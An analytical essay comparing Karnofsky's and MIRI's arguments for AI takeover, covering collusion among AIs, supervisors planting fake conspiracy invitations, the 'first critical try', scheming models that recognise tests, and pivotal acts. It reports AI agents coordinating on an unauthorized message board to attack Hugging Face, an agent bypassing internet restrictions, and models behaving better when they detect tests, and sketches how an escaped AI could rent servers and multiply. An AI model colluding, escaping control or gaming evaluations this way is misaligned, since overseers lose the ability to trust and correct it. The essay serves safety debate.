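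The best reply came from a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, who argued that companies will want their AIs to serve them and will use other AIs to supervise them. Karnofsky responded that this assumed powerful alignment techniques, and that he was asking only what AIs could do if they tried. The commenter answered that the argument didn't depend on such techniques, because nearly anything that lets AIs trust one another would also help the supervisors. For example, if an AI can email a fellow conspirator, a supervisor can pretend to be a conspirator and ask about the plan, or read the mailbox.

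Such traps could work even if they caught only some of the AIs. Suppose nine out of ten secret invitations come from supervisors. An AI that accepts one has only a 10 percent chance of finding a real ally, and otherwise it may expose itself. Copies of the same model might be able to recognize a genuine invitation, because each could consider what it would have written, but a supervisor could get the same model to write the fake ones.

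Another commenter pointed out that slave revolts have usually failed, and that billions of AIs would find it very hard to coordinate. Karnofsky prefers to compare the AIs to people in a revolution, who keep quiet for years and then join in once they see they might win. Copies of one model share the same training and can predict each other fairly well, which gives them an advantage over human rebels. They can also organize without permission, as when hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents joined a cyberattack in July 2026, according to the evaluation nonprofit METR. It is less clear that AIs trained by two hostile countries would trust each other.

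Points 34 and 35 of Yudkowsky's list give his theory of how AIs with different goals could come to trust each other. People often can't verify each other's promises, but an AI's behavior depends on its code, so another AI that was good enough at analyzing code could work out whether it would keep its word. Each AI could then cooperate only with those that would cooperate in return. An AI that planned to cheat would gain nothing, because the others would see this in its code and refuse to deal with it.

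In Yudkowsky's example, one AI secretly wants to make staples and designs a nanotechnological system. Another secretly wants to make paperclips and checks the design for its human operators. The designer commits itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets a dangerous design through, and the checker verifies the commitment and approves the design. For readers who find this too exotic, he suggests that the designer could hide a new superintelligence in the design, built so that the checker can verify that it will divide the universe between them. The two AIs would not need to trust each other, because the new one would enforce the agreement. He expects 20 superintelligences with different goals to cooperate in this way and leave humanity out, since people can't reason reliably about the AIs' code.

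For this to work, an AI would have to understand the other's network of billions of numbers, which nobody can do now, and be sure that it was looking at the version actually running. A superintelligence might manage both. But Yudkowsky adds in passing that the method "excludes human-level intelligences", so Karnofsky's human-level AIs couldn't use it. They would have to trust each other for more ordinary reasons, such as having the same training or the same fear of being shut down. Both arguments predict that AIs will combine against people, but evidence for one kind of cooperation is not necessarily evidence for the other.

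Christiano objected in 2022 that checks between AIs don't have to depend on what the AIs want. Developers can reward an AI for finding faults in another's proposals, and keep training it until it finds them. Training would favor an AI that reported faults over one that stayed silent to protect a conspiracy. The checks would fail only if AIs were inclined to collude and training couldn't select for ones that expose each other. Christiano thought Yudkowsky alternated between these two claims instead of defending both. He also saw little reason to expect AIs to become brilliant at manipulating people before they became brilliant at research, since developers would train them mainly for research.

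Christiano's proposal works best when people can confirm a fault after someone points it out. If they can't, they may reward complaints that merely sound convincing. But a human-level conspiracy would consist largely of things people can check, such as secret payments and rented servers. So his objection is stronger against Karnofsky's scenario than against Yudkowsky's, where people might not understand even an honest explanation from the checker.

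### The reasons MIRI gave

MIRI's main writings from 2022 and 2023 don't directly compare the two arguments, even in the most obvious place, Soares's July 2022 post *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. Soares puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90 percent and lists what would have to go right for humanity to survive. For instance, a leading organization must have enough time to align its AI, its staff must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones, and nobody may leak the technology. He doesn't argue that an unaligned AI could win. In the comments, titotal complained that Soares seemed to put the chance of that near 100 percent without even stating it as a premise.

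Bensinger answered a week later, mostly with reasons to think that humans reason poorly. Evolution never selected people for their ability to do science. The average person can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in a second, even though this is fairly simple reasoning. He also cited Go, and guessed that the world already had more than enough computing power to run an AGI. He then imagined a mind that could hold a hundred complicated mathematical structures in memory at once and see how they relate. He expected it to discover whole fields of science easily, and said that a network of separate brains and calculators would have a much harder time discovering many of the same things.

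This comes closest to an answer to Karnofsky. If a discovery requires somebody to see many things together, one researcher who can see them all will help more than many additional researchers who can each see only a few. Soares had made a similar argument in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, his 2021 response to a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He thought an AI would mainly need thought "of a deep and high-quality variety" to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He wrote that he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work from trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours from six-year-olds.

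He is surely right about the six-year-olds, but Karnofsky's copies are comparable to the engineers. People of ordinary ability have built nuclear weapons and sent astronauts to the Moon by dividing the work among thousands of specialists. Soares and Bensinger give good reasons to think one much better mind could do things a crowd could not. But they don't show that defeating humanity requires those things, and Karnofsky's scenario is designed to work without them.

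MIRI's more important reason is that it doesn't expect AI to remain at human level. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), which Bensinger wrote, says that any one of many advantages, including speed, mathematical ability, and more hardware, could be enough to take an AI quickly past human scientists. AI would stay close to human ability long enough for society to adapt only if none of these advantages did so. *The Problem*, a later introduction to MIRI's case, says that human brain size was limited because heads had to fit through a birth canal that could not grow much wider without making it difficult to walk, whereas engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times as much computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

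The argument from many advantages is persuasive if they are independent. With four advantages that each have a 50 percent chance of being enough, the chance that at least one is enough would be about 94 percent. But the same obstacle could hold back several of them. If progress depends on slow experiments, an AI that thinks faster, calculates better and runs on more chips may have to wait for the same results. (Soares makes the matching point about his own list of things that must go right, and admits that he can't simply multiply their probabilities.)

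One of the advantages MIRI lists is that finding a good AI takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky uses the same fact to calculate that there could be hundreds of millions of human-level AIs, while MIRI uses it to show that AI won't remain at human level for long. Karnofsky would probably accept much of MIRI's argument, since he expects these AIs to do research on AI. On MIRI's view, the world may pass through the stage he describes in a few months.

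Points 34 and 35 supply another reason. If advanced AIs would behave as a single agent, their number matters little, so there is little point in a separate argument about many AIs. Bensinger considered a world in which no single AI could kill everyone. He guessed that it wouldn't come about, and thought it would hardly improve humanity's chances if it did. He expected the AIs to combine their strength, and saw no reason for AIs that don't value human survival to stop one another from killing people. So MIRI accepted something like the argument from numbers as a fallback, though its own version mostly involves AIs that are more capable than people.

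MIRI's plan to save the world also required superhuman ability. Yudkowsky says in point 7 that people would already have solved the problem if ordinary means were enough, so a pivotal act must come from an AI that can work out things they can't. Millions of extra workers of ordinary ability might still accomplish more than today's institutions. Bensinger nearly admits this when discussing simulations of human brains. He thinks that if cautious developers could be run cheaply at 1,000 times the speed of everybody else, they could probably monitor the world for dangerous projects fairly easily, though he says getting to that stage safely is the hard part.

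### Reasons that nobody stated

Yudkowsky may also not have relied on this argument because he was writing for different readers than Karnofsky was, though this is a guess. Karnofsky was writing partly for people who found superintelligence hard to believe in, as one of his commenters noticed. Yudkowsky told readers who didn't already accept the basics to start elsewhere, so he had less need for an argument that assumed as little as possible about AI's abilities.

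Readers of Karnofsky's post can also respond to its argument from numbers with practical proposals, such as closer inspection of data centers, a limit on the number of copies, or a ban on military robots. Yudkowsky thought such proposals reassured people too easily, and he could make that point more forcefully with a superintelligence that could get around all of them. His claim that there is only one try also fits superintelligence better, because a hundred million AIs of ordinary ability would probably make some mistakes that people could survive.

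Habit may partly explain why MIRI did not rely on this argument. When MIRI's leaders wrote these essays, they had been thinking about a single mind that outgrows humanity for some 20 years, and for most of that time no company was running large numbers of copies of a useful AI.

Their 2025 book combines the two ideas. Sable does 14,000 years of thinking in 16 hours, as much as 7.7 million people could do by thinking nonstop for the same 16 hours. This is a small version of the population Karnofsky had in mind. But Sable thinks as one mind, so it never has to persuade its other parts to join in.

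### Warning time and defense

| | MIRI's argument | Karnofsky's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Ability of each AI | Far beyond any person or institution | That of a skilled person working remotely |
| Number of AIs | One may be enough | Probably millions or more |
| Cheap copies | Helpful but not essential | Essential |
| Cooperation | Unnecessary for one AI, or secured by reading code | Most AIs must side against people, or at least not help them |
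| Technology | A new way to live without people | Servers, robots and weapons, most of them of familiar kinds |
| Warning | Possibly none | Growing numbers, and probably some failed attempts |
| Main defense | Not building the AI | Also controlling computers and robots, and keeping AIs from conspiring |

Karnofsky assumes less than MIRI does about what an AI can do, but more about what many AIs will choose to do together. Readers who doubt that intelligence can produce miracles should find his argument easier to accept, while those who doubt that rival AIs would trust each other may prefer MIRI's. Together, the two scenarios make the overall risk higher than either does alone if a world that escapes a sudden superintelligence can still lose to a large population of weaker AIs. But their probabilities aren't independent, because both scenarios require AIs with goals that people didn't intend.

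People in Karnofsky's scenario would get more warning, since they could hardly miss hundreds of millions of AIs at work throughout the economy, though they might misread what they saw. Karnofsky expects scattered incidents in which AIs steal or lie, and thinks the world would keep using AI because it would be so profitable. Researchers could at least study those incidents, and governments could inspect the large data centers the AIs depended on. Developers could have AIs with different training check each other's work, and could refuse to connect AIs to weapons.

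Limiting the number of copies would help less than one might expect. Karnofsky considers a world in which people cautiously run human-level AI on only a tiny part of the available computers. He cites the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes such a world as full of "dry tinder". A single escaped AI could break into a few servers, recruit some people, and use its earnings to rent more computers. If it started with ten copies and doubled them every month, it would have about 41,000 after a year and 100 million after almost two. Karnofsky suggests that for much of that time, outsiders might see only people renting servers to trade on the financial markets.

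## Whether there is only one try

When somebody catches an AI stealing money or renting servers under a false name, people can find out what went wrong and try to fix it. In point 3 of his list, Yudkowsky says this stops working above a certain level of ability. He calls the first time anyone runs an AI at that level the "first critical try". If that AI has the wrong goals, he says, it kills everyone, and nobody is left to learn from the mistake. He thinks practically all of the real danger comes from having to get it right on that first try.

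### What makes a try critical

Yudkowsky defines the dangerous level by what an AI could do. An AI reaches it if it could build nanotechnology, with or without its operators' permission, or hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself. It also reaches that level if it understands people well enough to work them like machines through any channel they use to talk to it, or if it could improve itself until it had such abilities.

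An AI could therefore reach the dangerous level without anything unusual happening. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith notes that people won't necessarily know when the first critical try is happening. Succeeding on that try wouldn't end the problem either, because somebody may later build a more powerful AI. If each new generation independently had a 95 percent chance of being safe, humanity would have about a 60 percent chance of getting through ten of them.

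Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from experiments, and writes that weaker systems can supply all sorts of information without killing anyone. He thinks people would find out which ideas work within a hundred years if they could go back four years every time an AI destroyed everything. But in his view they have no such retries, and rival developers set them a deadline of about two years. He thinks either the single try or the deadline alone would already be a terrible threat by historical standards.

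Yudkowsky also thinks that having only one try deprives the field of experienced pessimists. Young scientists often start on a hard problem optimistically, run into difficulties they hadn't imagined, and become cynical veterans who warn the next generation. Nobody can gain that experience from a failed superintelligence, so he tells researchers to adopt the veterans' outlook in advance. This is sensible advice about overconfidence, but it doesn't show how hard this particular problem is.

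In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, all the researchers who commented on point 3 mostly agreed with it, but each had a reservation. One said the point is a truism if "dangerous" just means failure implies extinction. The same person thought a failed attempt at alignment might be easier to recover from than no attempt, but probably wouldn't be. Another suspected that getting alignment right on the critical try might largely mean limiting the AI's abilities until alignment works.

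The complaint about the truism is fair. Carlsmith observes that drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since a person killed by poison in it couldn't learn from the mistake. This isn't worrying because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes get very complicated things right the first time. The moon landing worked because engineers had practiced in similar enough situations where less was at stake. So point 3 is alarming only if practice on weaker AIs is poor preparation for stronger ones, which Yudkowsky argues in points 10 to 14.

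### Why practice might not carry over

To train an AI, developers let it act, judge what it did, and adjust it. They can't do this with an AI that is already dangerous and unaligned, because it might kill or deceive them before they could adjust it. According to point 10, they must therefore train the AI in safe conditions, and the resulting alignment must then hold in dangerous ones. Machine-learning researchers call such a change in conditions a distributional shift. For example, a program that learned to recognize pedestrians from daylight photographs may miss them at night.

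In point 11, Yudkowsky gives another reason for the gap besides safety. He says that large tasks such as building nanotechnology are too expensive to attempt and fail a million times, so the AI has to learn on cheaper tasks and then do something quite different.

One of the DeepMind researchers asked why developers should count on alignment carrying over to dangerous conditions when they could train the AI to do what they want in those conditions. If they retrain it at every small step, as Christiano expects, the shift in conditions will be much smaller than the one Yudkowsky describes. But the AI would still have to behave well the first time it had a real chance to take over, because it would be too late to correct it after a takeover.

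According to point 12, a large rise in intelligence is itself a drastic shift. A more intelligent AI has new options in the world and probably new ways of thinking, so a problem that developers suppressed with an early patch may come back. A DeepMind researcher mostly disagreed because the claim seemed to depend on the sharp left turn, which the researcher thought fairly unlikely.

In point 13, Yudkowsky claims that many problems won't appear until the AI is dangerous. One example is an AI that behaves better than it otherwise would to fool its developers. He doesn't know how early this would appear compared with the other problems, so he guesses about halfway through. If aligning a superintelligence involves 40 problems, about 20 would appear only after AIs had begun this kind of deception, and an AI could hide those from its developers too.

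The figure of one half comes only from assuming ignorance. The argument still works to some extent with other numbers, since any problem that appears after deception will be harder to see. Yudkowsky accepts that researchers could try to bring out later problems early, in weaker systems. For that to be enough, they would have to foresee all the problems, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions that still work in a superintelligence. He says this "sounds possibly kinda hard".

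Point 13 was among the most controversial within the DeepMind team. One researcher mostly agreed, expecting many problems to appear early and many others only later. Another pointed out that researchers can look for early examples of problems that wouldn't arise naturally. Researchers had already found AIs tampering with their rewards, and AIs competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation. A third mostly disagreed. They expected demonstrations of the problems, and doubted that these would be as hard to get, or as useless, as Yudkowsky seemed to think.

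The team was much more united in accepting point 14, which is about an AI that knows it could kill its creators. Yudkowsky argues that an AI would first seriously consider doing so when it expects to win and sees little to gain by waiting another month. Researchers can stage a similar situation with a weak AI and train it to refuse, but he expects this training to produce a patch that fits the staged situation and breaks in a superintelligence, which would have very different thoughts. Two of the DeepMind researchers who mostly agreed with the point still thought that people could safely create similar situations and learn from them.

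### Learning before the critical try

Christiano's first disagreement in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* is about point 3. He thinks Yudkowsky switches between claiming that people must get alignment right on the first critical try and claiming that they can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano accepts the first claim and rejects the second. Researchers already have small models of alignment failures, standards for understanding a network's insides they can't yet meet, and theoretical questions they can't yet answer. He thinks they can make progress on all three by ordinary trial and error.

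Yudkowsky often draws conclusions that would need something close to the second claim, though he doesn't literally make it and says the opposite in point 3. Given Christiano's distinction, Yudkowsky has to argue that the lessons people learn from weaker AIs will be too few, or will stop applying when they matter.

Christiano thinks that having only one try makes the institutional problem vastly harder but has much less effect on the scientific one. Normally, a failure forces engineers to fix their design and settles their arguments about what was wrong with it. But he thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it before it is too late. A commenter was more hopeful that many products might require some alignment, since nobody could deploy an AI to run the power grid if it kept doing unsafe things. However,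 such an AI would only need to be reliable in normal use, which is a much weaker requirement than being safe when it could seize power.

Christiano also rejects the argument that deception will hide half the problems. He thinks researchers can study deception in advance. In his view, the other problems add little to the danger, because everyone dies anyway if researchers fail to solve deception, and solving it would let them see the other problems and work on them.

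This is a good answer if people can tell whether they have solved deception. Suppose a training method makes an AI stop lying in every test. The AI may have become honest, or it may have learned to recognize the tests. Researchers who think they have solved the problem may then trust everything else the AI shows them. Christiano hopes that better tools for looking inside networks will help researchers distinguish the two cases, and he thinks Yudkowsky is far too pessimistic about these tools.

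Another commenter took a position between the two men. He thought that even if humanity did everything right and learned all it could before the first critical try, this might prevent only the embarrassing failures. Failures that nobody could have prepared for might still occur now and then. How much this matters would depend on how often such surprises occur and how long people must live with dangerous AIs before other AIs can finish solving alignment for them. Christiano himself says that no current plan for alignment is very likely to work without a lot of revision.

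### Before and After

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in their 2025 book, where they call the two periods "Before" and "After". In the first, an AI can neither kill everyone nor resist having its goals changed. In the second, it "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed." They compare the problem to launching a spacecraft, since engineers can test the parts on the ground but can do much less about a fault after launch.

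MIRI's online supplement to the book gives a more familiar example. Suppose you are thinking of making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country. You might first make him the mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. This isn't a very good test, because the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up and take the job away. As a real dictator, he could order the army to intimidate parliament.

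The supplement considers tricking an AI into thinking that it can take over, much as one might try to make Bob believe that he already controls the army. Researchers would need to know that the AI's state of mind during the trick matched the one it would have when it could really take over. They could know this only from a theory of how such minds work, and they can't fully test that theory until the AI can really take over. The AI's mind will probably also change as it develops into a superintelligence.

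Boaz Barak, the computer scientist who had argued that AI wouldn't take over the world, replied in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) and the discussion below it. By then he was working on alignment at OpenAI. He thought there would be many Bobs, each a little more capable and with a little more responsibility than the last. Today's Bobs do short programming tasks, and later ones would do the work of an intern, then of a senior employee who manages other Bobs. One might eventually run a real town. For the book's story to come true, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else, which Barak found highly unlikely. If alignment goes badly, he expects visible failures that grow in size, so that humanity will have "had many shots and missed them all."

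Barak said several times that current methods weren't good enough and that people might explain the failures away. But he disputed that alignment would work one day and collapse the next, as it does in the book when Sable finishes its 16-hour run. He agreed that today's lessons might not apply if superintelligence required a completely new kind of AI, but thought superintelligence would then be further away.

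One commenter replied that gradual progress doesn't remove the gap, because at some point people still go from observing their failures to dying of them. Another granted this but doubted that it showed much. He said that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, and that Yudkowsky's abstract argument can't show that alignment is less likely to keep working in a new setting. Someone else answered that an AI that can confidently take over has a reason to betray people that a weaker one mostly lacks. That difference is real, but it matters only if the AI's goals would make a takeover worthwhile.

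Several participants discussed what people could learn from AIs that are close to the dangerous level. In one simple model, an AI's estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it attacks when the estimate reaches 23 percent. It behaves well for the first 22 days, so the developers see no takeover attempt, which is what they most need to study. If they can trick the AI into overestimating its chances by five points, it attacks on day 18, when its real chance is 18 percent. If they stop it, they can learn from a genuine attempt, but they have taken an 18 percent risk of losing everything. They must still find a way to keep the AI from attacking once its estimate passes 23 percent.

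One commenter raised a more detailed objection about scheming AIs, which hide their real aims from their developers. He described a case in which all schemers above ability level X can hide reliably, a takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level Y, and weaker schemers are willing to wait for stronger ones. Researchers could then study only schemers below X, but would need methods that work all the way up to Y. The schemers they caught would also be unrepresentative, because they would be the ones that were bad at hiding. The commenter called this case relatively pessimistic and expected that people probably could study schemers in advance. He suggested, for example, creating schemers whose goals conflict with each other's, since they would have less reason to wait for each other and might take risks or accept deals.

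Barak agreed that scheming and collusion were among the hardest problems to study. But he didn't see why a model would care only about taking over the world, identify with its successors, and wait for one of them to act. He also pointed out that there will be many copies of many companies' models. Even if every copy calculates correctly whether to escape, some may try and get caught. In the threshold model, people could learn from those attempts.

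### Whether there has to be such a moment

Barak objected that treating a takeover as a single event oversimplifies it, because AIs will develop the necessary abilities at different times. Carlsmith had addressed a related question in 2024 by distinguishing four situations in which AIs would have the power to disempower humanity.

| Situation | What would lead to disaster | What might prevent it |
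|---|---|---|
| One AI could take over alone | That AI tries | Keeping everyone else strong enough to stop any one AI |
| Several AIs could take over together | All of them join in and coordinate | Relying less on AIs to guard other AIs, and making it hard for them to conspire |
| Several AIs could disempower people by seizing power at about the same time, without coordinating | They all do so within a short period, perhaps during a war | Harder to prevent, since stopping them from communicating isn't enough |
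| Several AIs could do the same over a longer period | People fail to correct one seizure after another | Noticing each seizure and recovering before the next |

*On first critical tries in AI alignment* treats the start of each situation as a separate critical try. Carlsmith thinks people might avoid the first situation, and should try to. The second is harder to avoid, because the obvious way to keep a superintelligent AI in check is to use other powerful AIs, which might then be able to take over together with it. He thinks some group of AIs will probably be in that position eventually if development continues.

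Spreading power among several AIs gives people more chances to learn. One AI might try to seize a company's servers and fail because the others don't help it. This view is more hopeful than Yudkowsky's, but it depends on the AIs being unable or unwilling to coordinate.

The same question came up in reviews of the 2025 book. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, her review for the magazine Asterisk, complained that the book only partly explains some of its premises. A rebuttal, *Contra Collier on IABIED*, stressed that the "It" in the book's title is a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world. A reply, apparently from Collier, suggested that the real disagreement was whether gradual progress gives people more than one shot. The reply didn't claim that gradual progress would definitely save them, but said there was a pretty strong argument that it might, which the book hadn't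 dealt with adequately.

Both sides have a point, because they are counting different failures. A failure with an AI strong enough to take over can happen only once, but people may learn from a great many failures before it. Lawfare (2025) lists what will happen before the first superhuman AI as one of three questions that the book doesn't settle. Much of policy depends on the answer. Transformer's *Book Review* grants that shutting everything down now may be sensible if people might get no warning before superintelligence.

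### The failures so far

By late 2026, AI companies had many failures to study. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AIs for deception, published a paper co-written by Barak. They had trained OpenAI's models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. In tests, the model o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent after this training.

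But the models could often recognize the tests. During one OpenAI training run, the share of cases in which a model's written reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. The researchers also found evidence that models behaved better when they believed they were in a test. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the tests, and running more tests that the models recognize can't show how much.

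This is a mild version of the deception in point 13, at a level of ability too low for it to kill anyone. Yudkowsky can say that it makes test results less trustworthy, as he expected. Christiano can say that researchers found it early, measured it, and looked at its effect on the results, as he had said they could. In the discussion of Barak's post, another of the paper's co-authors was gloomier. He expected that if nobody solves the problem, the rate of bad behavior in tests would go to zero, which would look like progress. He also expected companies to be tempted to train away the behavior they could see without fixing its cause.

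A larger failure affected another company in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, in its *Brief independent investigation...* (August 2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to understand how the test would score them. A week after the attack ended, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

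OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until late August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In September an agent in another training run got past a restriction on internet access. OpenAI responded with a wider pause covering its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

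Barak had predicted that failures would grow visibly in size, and these events fit that so far. People survived the attack and studied it, and OpenAI gave up training time afterwards. The events are also hard to reconcile with a story in which AIs seem perfectly helpful until they win. The list doesn't require that story, though, since it predicts that many problems will show up early.

MIRI can answer that OpenAI was late to notice what its agents had done, and that another agent got around a different restriction about two months later. One commenter on Barak's post complained in 2025 that developers see failures growing and respond with one-off patches. A pause does more than a patch, but it doesn't fix the underlying cause by itself.

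Neither side learned much from the Hugging Face attack about an AI that expects to win. If METR is right about the agents' motive, they weren't attempting a takeover. One commenter said in 2025 that he would expect people to get several chances to learn if, before any AI could succeed at a takeover, some AI seized its company's data center or won its leaders' trust and did further damage before getting caught. He didn't expect this to happen. The Hugging Face attack fell some way short of that kind of failure.

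Unlike MIRI, Anthropic's alignment team is betting that developers can get more than one try. *Putting up Bumpers* proposes that even if developers can't solve alignment, they can catch a misaligned model and correct it. It limits this proposal to early AGI systems, where it is most plausible. The plan works only if people notice the misalignment before the model can do something irreversible. OpenAI took a week to trace the July attack to its own agents, and a more capable AI might need less than a week to do something irreversible.

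## Why MIRI said a pivotal act was required, and the replies

Yudkowsky doesn't think it is enough for one group to build a safe AI on the first critical try, because any of its competitors might still build an unsafe one. He thinks the group must also use its AI to stop them all from doing so. A pivotal act is any single action that would achieve this.

### What counts as pivotal

The term comes from Arbital, where *Pivotal act* defines it as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". The definition looks so far ahead because Yudkowsky expects superintelligence to settle humanity's future permanently. Arbital originally also called it pivotal if an AI killed everyone, since that too would make a difference in a billion years. This was confusing because destroying the world is much easier than saving it, so the difficulty of a pivotal act depended heavily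 on which kind was meant. In November 2021 Yudkowsky let another user of the term rewrite the entry. It now reserves "pivotal act" for good outcomes, and uses "existential catastrophe" for bad ones and "astronomically significant event" for both.

Arbital warns against stretching the term and explains its limits with a deck of cards, dealt until an ace turns up. A red ace is a superintelligence that saves the world, a black ace is one that destroys it, and most other cards are weaker AIs that don't end the game. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10 to 90 percent would be pivotal, while one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent would be highly desirable but not pivotal.

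In one of Arbital's examples, an AI scans the brains of 50 researchers and runs them on computers at 10,000 times normal speed. Each researcher could then do more than 800 years of alignment work in a month. They might still fail, but their chances would be so much better that Arbital counts the scan as pivotal. Making some people far more intelligent than anyone alive today also counts. So a pivotal act doesn't have to be an attack, although people have argued mostly about the ones that are.

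It is less clear how long the protection must last. When somebody suggested dropping a nuclear weapon on every chip factory, Yudkowsky said this wasn't what he meant by pivotal, because people would rebuild the factories within a generation and face the same problem again. The other person answered that if AI was going to kill everyone within six months to two years, a ten-year delay would give researchers five to twenty times as long to solve alignment, which would surely change the odds a great deal. Yudkowsky wanted something that would suspend AGI development until people chose to resume it.

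Many people who use the term probably don't know its definition. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* suggests that the term spread mainly after MIRI published its 2021 conversations, and that most readers picked it up from context. A commenter on the same post objected that looking for a pivotal act replaces the messy problem of reducing AI risk with a tidy one that may be harder. He challenged readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years.

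### The premises

Yudkowsky's argument that somebody must carry out a pivotal act rests on five of the points in his list.

1. Others catch up (point 4). Two years after one group becomes able to destroy the world, five more can do it too, because suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. If all the leading powers agree to hold back, this only delays the problem, unless progress in both chips and software stops all over the world.
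2. A weak AI doesn't stop them (point 5). A sponge is very safe, Yudkowsky writes, but building one doesn't prevent Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later.
3. Somebody must therefore use an AGI to do something very large while only one or a few groups have one (point 6).
4. An AI that can do something so large can't be safe merely because it is weak (point 7).
5. People can't make up for this by checking the AI's plan before they carry it out (point 30).

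If all five are true, somebody has to run an AI that could kill everyone and rely on its alignment. In point 9 Yudkowsky compares this to running a nuclear reactor, which melts down unless its design actively prevents it. A careful developer can't limit itself to AIs it knows how to control, because a less careful developer will build more powerful ones.

### "Burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs". GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips on which companies train and run most large AIs. In the example, an AI designs nanomachines that find and destroy these chips all over the world.

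Yudkowsky says he doesn't advocate using nanomachines to burn all the GPUs, because nanomachines that had to work in the open, among people and animals, would be needlessly hard to align. He uses the example to gauge how powerful the AI would have to be, and calls it "a mild overestimate". Someone with a proposal for aligning AI can ask whether it would work on an AI that could burn all the GPUs. Yudkowsky thinks many clever-sounding proposals fail this test, either because the resulting AI would be too weak or because a strong enough AI would not be easy to align.

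He chose an act that he wouldn't carry out. He believes that all the known pivotal acts lie outside the Overton window, the range of ideas people can respectably discuss in public. If the example outrages someone, he can truthfully reply that he doesn't want to do it. But this makes his claim hard to assess. He has mentioned an easier act, the least difficult one he can see, but hasn't named it, so other people can't judge whether it would take an AI almost as dangerous as the one that burns GPUs or a much safer one.

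His readers found practical problems with the example. Ordinary processors can do much of the same work as GPUs, and chip designers could study the nanomachines and build chips that the nanomachines wouldn't recognize. One reply was that a group with such an AI could respond to these countermoves. Another reader asked what would stop the nearest government from seizing the AI as soon as the chips melted.

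Yudkowsky argued that somebody would need to carry out a pivotal act, but he admitted that he didn't see how anyone would realistically get into a position to do so "in anything like the current world", even if somebody had solved alignment. His best suggestion was that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might form a secret team or make an emergency pact with the government of Singapore. The reader doubted that a small country could resist pressure from larger ones. Yudkowsky still thought that getting into position looked much less hopeless than aligning the AI.

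### How quickly others catch up

Nobody can yet measure how long rivals would need to match an AI that can destroy the world. The closest evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained network so that anyone with enough hardware can run and modify it. The time these models take to match the best closed ones gives a rough idea of how long a leader can stay ahead.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from a research institute that tracks AI progress, includes an estimate by Edwards and Emberson from May 2026. They found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on an index that combines many tests. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, and Epoch AI gives it 151.6 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier,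 has 153.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days after Kimi K2.6 and has 159.4. (The margin of error for a single model is wider than the gap, so the average is more informative than any one comparison.)

Other estimates are similar. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, estimates a gap of three to seven months on Epoch's index since the release of the open model DeepSeek-R1. It cautions that Epoch tests models in a simple standard setup, without the software that developers train them to use. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks AIs can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla promotes open models, but its figure is close to Epoch's. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open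 model was 93 days behind and the best American open model was 177 days behind.

The true gap may be larger than four months. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for as easily, and suggests that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months. Open models also seem to lag somewhat more at hacking, which is more relevant to a takeover than most other skills. Barry puts that lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

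All these figures are well under two years, so Yudkowsky's first premise looks sound, at least for current AI. Closed developers overtake each other even faster. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on Epoch's index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and the median leading model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

A leader that wanted to stay ahead might do so for longer than this. Raschka counts from a closed model's public release, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. In April 2026 Epoch AI asked whether open developers could compete through methods such as distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one. If they depend on this, a company could slow them down by keeping its best model to itself. Few people can run the largest open models. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's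 setup for Kimi K3 requires at least 64 specialized chips. But Yudkowsky's argument requires only five other groups to catch up, and many companies and governments can afford 64 chips.

A short lead also makes a pivotal act harder. If rivals are four months behind and AI improves gradually, they can defend themselves with AIs nearly as good as the leader's, and the leader would have little chance of destroying their chips. If AI suddenly improves ten times as fast, four months will bring as much progress as 40 months do now, and the leader may have enough power to act. So the argument depends on a fast takeoff as well as on rivals being close behind. In a gradual takeoff, other developers would still be dangerous, but no single group could stop them all.

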